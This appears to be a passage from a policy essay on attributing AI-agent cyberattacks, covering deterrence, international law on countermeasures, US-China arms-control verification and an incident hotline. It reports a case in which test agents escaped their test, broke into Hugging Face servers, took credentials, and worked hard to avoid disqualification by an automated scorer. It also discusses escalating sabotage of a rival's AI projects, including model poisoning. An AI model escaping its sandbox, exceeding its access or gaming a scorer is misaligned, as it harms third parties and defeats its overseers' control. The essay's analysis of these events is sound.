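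Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose an alert makes the defender 75% sure that A is guilty, which is enough to retaliate. The defender then adds a forensic test, which raises the probability to 95% half the time and lowers it to 55% the other half. The defender now retaliates only if the test raises the probability. If A is guilty, its chance of facing retaliation after an alert falls from 100% to about 63%.

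The test can still be worth running. If A is innocent, the test cuts the chance that the defender wrongly retaliates after an alert from 100% to 10%. For a company whose counter-attack might hit a hospital, that protection is probably worth more than the lost deterrence.

A defender can deter attacks better by committing in advance to retaliate, but Baliga and colleagues show that it should not always commit to retaliating more after every signal. Some signals are just as likely when the suspect has done nothing as when it has attacked, and retaliating after those only raises *r*₀. The presumption in the August memorandum works a little like such a commitment, because it makes the government more willing to act when the evidence is ambiguous. It would be easier to defend if it applied only to signals that distinguish criminals from governments reasonably well.

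### Countermeasures against the wrong state

International law allows a state to respond to another's wrongdoing with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise break an obligation to that state. The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the standard statement of the rules. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state meet its obligations, not to punish it. It must also be proportionate and not involve force. The injured state must normally first demand that the other state stop, although it can take urgent measures to protect its rights.

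A state may take countermeasures only against the state that is actually responsible. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If that assessment is wrong, the state may itself be responsible for a wrongful act, and on the usual reading an honest mistake doesn't excuse it.

This rule is stricter than the one in the August memorandum. American officials may presume that a group has no connection to a government, but the presumption does not protect them abroad if they are wrong. A participating company's mistakes would also count as the United States' own, because a state is responsible for people who act on its instructions.

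Countermeasures are an awkward justification for hacking into criminals' computers. Suppose a gang in one country rents a server in another. If the second country has done nothing wrong, the United States could not justify an attack on that server as a countermeasure against it. A state can sometimes plead necessity instead, whoever is to blame, but only when an essential interest faces a grave and imminent danger. A theft from one company would rarely qualify. Governments also disagree about whether every intrusion into a foreign computer breaks international law. France regards such intrusions as potential violations of sovereignty, while Britain has denied that a separate rule against violating sovereignty exists.

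### The case for authorised private action, and its critics

The case for the American programme starts with the scale of the losses. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* puts American consumers' reported losses to computer-enabled crime in 2025 at more than $20.8 billion. Many of the gangs operate from abroad. Private companies have the skills to pursue them and often hold the evidence, since they or their customers are the victims.

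Authorised action is also safer than letting victims retaliate alone. Two Republican congressmen have proposed licensing cyber "privateers", named after the private ships that governments once allowed to attack their enemies. The August programme is more cautious because somebody outside the company has to approve the target, and other agencies can warn that an attack would interfere with their own operations.

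The critics doubt these checks will be enough. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that a company could face serious consequences if it mistook a foreign government for a criminal group. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* adds that operations against criminals could provoke larger attacks by hostile states that work with them. Both are law firms advising possible participants, so they have reason to stress the risks, but there is a precedent for such retaliation. When the FBI disrupted a Chinese hacking operation known as Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic, and stopped only when they realised whom they were attacking. Raghavan and colleagues note that a private company wouldn't have that protection.

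Others object that the plan is unfinished. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the plan lacks details that will decide whether it works. In KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026), Stacy O'Mara of the security company Armadin said she was in "wait and see" mode, particularly about legal protections. Arthur Tellis, a former Defense Department official, expected companies to be better at surveillance than at disrupting gangs.

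A company paid for each operation would have an interest in finding targets, and it may also supply much of the evidence against them. Unless the two directors checked that evidence independently, their written approval would add little.

Tellis's distinction seems right, and it suggests that the programme might do the most good against long-running operations. When a fraud ring operates for months, investigators have time to confirm who runs it, and they can use secret surveillance to improve the evidence before anybody damages a machine. An AI intrusion moves much faster. OpenAI reports that in July its agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Two directors in different departments would struggle to approve a reliable counter-attack in that time, and skipping their review would remove the programme's main safeguard.

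### Deterring an attack that nobody ordered

Deterrence works by changing an attacker's decision. The attackers in the model decide whether the gain from an attack is worth the risk of retaliation. Judging by the transcripts, no person at OpenAI made that decision in July, so no threat of retaliation could have changed it.

Nobody has shown that agents like these would leave a target alone because its owner might retaliate. The agents did make choices, and they went to great lengths to avoid disqualification by the automated scorer, but a counter-attack by Hugging Face would have been a very different penalty. It might have ended some agents' runs, which were going to end anyway, or cut off one machine, which other agents could try to replace. A credible threat might also have led them to hide better.

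The developer is a better target for deterrence, although not for a counter-attack. It decides how carefully to isolate a test and whether to stop one after a warning. The aim is then to make carelessness expensive. Suppose better isolation costs a developer 1 and cuts the chance of an escape from 10% to 2%. The developer gains by paying for it if an escape would cost it more than

1 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5.

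If victims could trace only half of all escapes, the penalty for each traced one would have to exceed 25 to have the same effect. Tracing therefore matters for accidents as well as crimes, but a court or regulator can impose the penalty months later, when the facts are clearer.

Current law may not reliably impose that penalty. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the British law on computer misuse, and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause serious harm online should be an offence. Such an offence would match the fault in a case like July's better than a law about intentional access does. The law would have to treat developers that come forward more leniently than those that hide. Hugging Face learned who was responsible only after OpenAI got in touch, and a developer that expected the same punishment either way would have had good reason to stay silent.

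## When states judge each other's AI systems

A developer in a rival country would have had even more reason than OpenAI to stay silent in July. Schneier raised the hypothetical case of the model coming from a Chinese company. The American government would then have had much the same evidence as Hugging Face, but it already distrusted the suspect and could have responded with sanctions or a cyberattack.

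### Five days with a Chinese model

Suppose a Chinese company had run the same test, its agents had escaped in the same way, and everyone had learned the facts on the same dates. The table shows what each government could have known between Hugging Face's disclosure and the developer's announcement if the companies had passed on what they knew.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent has broken into an American company, which doesn't know whose it is | Only what Hugging Face has published |
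| 17 July | A Chinese customer has asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected its data | Nothing new, because the company doesn't suspect its own agents |
| 19 July | Nothing new | The company has seen odd behaviour in a test but hasn't connected it with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The evidence includes the name of a Chinese company's server | The company has matched the stolen credentials to its own agents |
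| 21 July | The company says that its test escaped | The same |

The most dangerous moment for Washington would have been just before the announcement, when investigators had the server's name but no innocent explanation for it. By itself, a Chinese name would have been as weak a clue as OpenAI's, but it would have fitted what many officials expected. After the July incidents, Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that Chinese systems could soon attack American organisations autonomously. Somebody expecting such an attack could easily mistake an escaped test for one.

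Washington could also have identified the right company but wrongly assumed the Chinese state had given the order. The opposite mistake is more likely now that runaway tests are familiar. A government that had planned an attack could say a test had escaped, and Washington might believe it.

Even a truthful answer from Beijing could have made matters worse. If American officials had asked about the intrusion on 18 July, their Chinese counterparts would have replied that they knew nothing about it. A guilty government would have said the same, so Washington would have learned almost nothing from the denial, which would have looked like a lie when the company confessed three days later. Such ignorance is realistic. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI itself didn't notice what its agents were doing until after the FBI had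 heard about the intrusion. Chinese officials might also have seen the accusation as a pretext and any American response as an unprovoked attack.

The Cloud Security Alliance, whose analysis Gallagher and colleagues describe, found that the agents issued malformed or pointless commands and made little effort at stealth. This might have made Washington hesitate, since it is evidence against a careful human spy, though weaker evidence against a state that had given agents a target and left them to pursue it on their own.

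A model from one country has already entered another government's system. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia and the United States are close allies, which presumably made it easier to believe that the breach was an accident.

### The security dilemma

Governments can misjudge each other in this way even when neither wants a conflict. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem called the security dilemma. For example, a state might build hacking agents to find holes in its own networks. Its rival sees that the agents could also be used to attack and builds some too, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) credits Robert Jervis with showing how states whose goals are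 compatible can still end up at war.

The dilemma is worse in some conditions than in others. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) considered whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether a state preparing to defend itself looks different from one preparing to attack.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | The most dangerous case: states have reason to strike first and can't recognise a peaceful rival | States still alarm each other, but each can make itself fairly safe |
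| Preparations look different | Aggression is tempting, but a state can see it coming | The safest case |

AI for hacking belongs in the top row, because the same model can be used for attack or defence. Which column it belongs in is less clear. Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), also by Schneier, argues that models are getting better at both and that nobody can enable one without the other. A defender with a good model can find a vulnerability first, but then has to get the fix installed on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix.

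A small calculation shows how much trust restraint requires. Suppose two states can each hold back their AI programme or race ahead. A state that wants only security gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is better when

4*q* > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* has to be more than two-thirds. Good defences make it less dangerous to be the only one holding back. If they raise the worst result from 0 to 1, *q* has to be only more than a half. But when peaceful and aggressive programmes look alike, neither state can learn much about *q* by watching the other's equipment.

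### Why AI is hard to inspect

Arms control is one way out of the dilemma, but it requires each side to be able to recognise violations. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the explanation lies in how those uses affect the information states can get about each other. They compare technologies on two scales. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Inspectors have to look more closely when it is low. The second, integration, is how deeply the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. If a technology is highly integrated, close inspection also exposes a lot of information unrelated to the agreement.

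*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes the underlying trade-off. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promises, without revealing so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If no form of inspection can do both, the states keep arming even though each would prefer a deal. One of the paper's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where the access inspectors needed could also have helped Iraq's enemies plan an attack.

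AI does badly on both scales. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, its cooling equipment and its power lines. The power it uses indicates roughly how many chips are running. A count of the chips gives an upper limit on the computing they can do, because

computing = number of chips × speed of each × share of that speed in use × time.

For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The building would look the same from above whether the owner used all of these operations to train one large model or to run a finished model for customers. With that many operations, a finished model with 100 billion weights could process about 1.5 quadrillion tokens, on the rough rule of two operations per weight per token.

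The timing of the power use may hint at whether the computers are training a model or serving customers, since customers' demand rises and falls over the day while a training run continues through the night. But an owner who wanted to hide a training run could serve customers at the same time. Even an analyst who was sure that a model was in training wouldn't know whether it was learning to design medicines or to break into power stations.

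The chip count is uncertain. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries' data centres, a practice that a new American rule restricts. An inspector who counted only the chips inside China would have missed the rented ones. Using a finished model also takes far less computing than training it, so satellites would not have detected the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

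AI is also highly integrated. The same model can write advertisements for a shop and software for an army. Even the American and Chinese AI industries depend on each other, as Sherman (2026) pointed out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, after an American company used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by an American model. An inspector who wanted to know what a data centre was for would have to see customers' work, trade secrets and perhaps the weights. Weights are especially awkward to inspect because, unlike missiles, they can be copied, and anyone with a copy has the model.

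### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

States that can't inspect each other's AI projects might threaten them instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state will disable a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of "mutual assured destruction". States that expect to lose such a project have little reason to start one.

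According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a state could escalate from cyberattacks or poisoning a rival's model to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or the supply of chips. States have taken similar action against nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's, and the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's during the Second World War.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly solve the problem of reading a rival's intentions. They argue that a rival's very powerful AI endangers other states even if the rival keeps control of it, because the rival could use it against them. A state therefore doesn't need to know whether the rival wants superintelligence for medicine or for conquest. The argument is strong, but the state still has to know that the project is meant to build superintelligence, and it can't tell that from the outside of a data centre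 either.

Even a fairly good guess would lead to many mistakes. Suppose a state watches 20 large data centres, one of which houses a project it would want to stop. Its analysts recognise the dangerous data centre 90% of the time and wrongly suspect each of the other 19 10% of the time. On average they will suspect 0.9 dangerous data centres and 1.9 ordinary ones, so a suspected data centre has only a 32% chance of being the dangerous one. The mistakes would also undermine the threat, as false alarms do in the model by Baliga and colleagues.

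Jason Ross Arnold raised this difficulty in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that a state which watches chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja expect that foreign intelligence services could learn a good deal about projects this large. They seem right about a project's size and timetable, and a spy who read the staff's messages might also learn its aims. But spying on a developer can't reveal what the developer itself doesn't know. OpenAI had complete records of its agents in July but didn't find out what they had done until the 20th.

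*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that stability depends on sabotage as well as visibility, because each side has to be able to carry out its threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this ability may not last. If AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. The paper acknowledges that Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks as a last resort. But companies have good reasons to improve their security anyway, to prevent theft of their models, and each improvement takes away one of the milder options.

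Runaway agents would make the standoff even more dangerous, because a campaign of sabotage might begin with the same steps that the July agents took at Hugging Face. If a Chinese model had taken those steps while both countries were threatening each other's projects, Washington could reasonably have feared for the rest of its AI industry. A state could also suspect sabotage when there was no intruder, since training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons and a saboteur who wants to stay hidden will try to make the damage look like one of those failures.

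### What an agreement could verify

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check an agreement without requiring states to reveal everything. One relies on security features built into AI chips, and two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine these approaches to check each other's compliance, but much of the technology still needs to be built or seriously tested.

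How much these methods would help depends on the rule. Rules about the amount of computing are easier to check than rules about what it is used for.

| Possible rule | What could help to check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No more than a set number of chips | Satellites, power records and registers of chip sales | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
| No training run above a set size | Monitoring devices attached to the chips | Whether the owner has split one run into several |
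| No training for cyberattacks | Inspection of the training data, or repetition of some training steps | Whether material that teaches defence also teaches attack |
| No release of a model before safety tests | Hardware that certifies which model passed the tests and which one is running | Whether the tests missed something |
| No major military operation without a human decision | Access to commanders and their records | Whether the person made a real decision or just approved what the system proposed |

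In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on the last rule, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The rule may be useful as a shared norm, but the victim of a cyberattack could not tell from the attack itself whether a commander had approved it.

Attested hardware is probably the best prospect for easing Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because it can keep the weights secret. But a state has at least as much time, money and skill to extract the hardware's keys as any other owner. Even with attested hardware, inspectors would still have to agree on what counts as training for an attack (the third row of the table).

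An emergency could require these tools before they are ready. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, expects Trump and Xi to negotiate a halt only after an AI disaster with many deaths. Harris told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that Washington would then have to make sure China had stopped, and that the technology to do so with confidence doesn't exist. A halt to all large training would be easier to check than a promise to train only harmless models, because it is a rule about quantity, though hidden and rented chips would still be a problem.

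### The incident channel

For now the two governments are attempting something smaller. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced regular talks on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. By mid-November the talks had produced few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times.

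The United States and China already have hotlines, but these would have been little use in July. Elmgren and Koh explain in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a call on the military line needs 48 hours' notice, far longer than the July agents needed to spread through Hugging Face's servers. Calls on the main hotline also went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

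Before the September summit, Elmgren and Koh proposed a voluntary channel for technical facts. They would keep accusations out of it and handle clear attacks by a state elsewhere, which would make the channel easier to agree on and harder to politicise. But in the first days of an incident like July's, when a mistaken reprisal is most likely, nobody knows whether it is an attack by a state. Officials should therefore be able to use the channel for any unexplained intrusion by an AI agent and leave blame until later.

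Even a true explanation is hard to make believable. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche doubts that either government would know how to assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". An assurance alone does little, so the channel has to carry details that the other side can check.

| Message | How it would help | Its weakness |
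|---|---|---|
| The victim sends times, addresses and the names of stolen accounts | Developers in the other country can search their records | A real attacker learns what the victim has found |
| The other government replies that it doesn't know yet and is looking | It avoids a denial that it may have to withdraw | It costs nothing to say |
| The developer identifies the run and says when it stopped | The victim can check that the activity stopped then | An attacker can stop too |
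| The developer lists what its agents took | The victim can replace credentials it had missed | The list may be incomplete |
| The developer supplies the agents' instructions and logs | These are the best evidence of what it wanted | It can choose or alter what it hands over, and honest logs expose its model's abilities |
| The victim's government says what defensive steps it is taking | The other side is less likely to mistake them for an attack | It may give an attacker time to prepare |

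Suppose, for illustration, that Washington is 80% sure an intrusion was deliberate. If it was an accident, there is a 60% chance that the developer can supply matching details within three days. If it was deliberate, there is a 5% chance that the attacker can fake them convincingly. The probability that the intrusion was deliberate then falls to 25% if the details arrive and rises to about 90% if they don't. Silence is still a dangerous reason to retaliate, because four out of ten honest developers in this example would fail to answer in time.

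A developer can't answer if it doesn't know what its agents have done. Anthropic's July review uncovered break-ins dating back to April, and Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told Gallagher and colleagues that "we actually have no idea" how widespread autonomous hacking is. If only the responsible country could open an exchange, the channel would fail in many important cases, so the victim must be able to open one too. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but would start on the channel anyway, because waiting for better reporting may take too long.

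Experts disagree about when to use the channel. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could be enough to justify it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would keep minor cases out of the channel, but it might also have excluded the July intrusion, which did not shut down anything like a hospital. Since the aim is to prevent a mistaken reprisal, the sensitivity of the system an agent enters matters at least as much as the damage it does. An agent entering a missile command network would be an emergency even if it did no damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks that news of an incident in nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

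The channel also needs people at each end who understand the evidence. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department and CAISI on the American side, and the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, on the Chinese side. They prefer civilian agencies because China has broken off military talks in past disputes. The two militaries are currently talking, though. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they also held talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November.

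The governments could review incidents together. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren include such reviews among the functions of a standing dialogue, along with shared definitions and routine information exchanges. The July case offers a modest precedent. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI and the outside investigators from METR and Redwood both published their reports in Chinese as well as English. Chinese readers could therefore examine the published evidence that no one had ordered the attack.

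In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) recommends as a model the 1971 Soviet-American agreement, which covered nuclear accidents and required warnings of some planned missile launches. Ruhl would have governments notify each other of large training runs and new military AI systems. They could also give notice of dangerous cyber tests, including the dates and the addresses of the machines involved. If one of those addresses later appeared in a victim's logs, the innocent explanation would have been on record before the incident. A dishonest government could register a sham test as an alibi, so investigators would still have to check that the agents' actions matched the declared test. Governments might also refuse to give notice because it would show rivals which machines to spy on.
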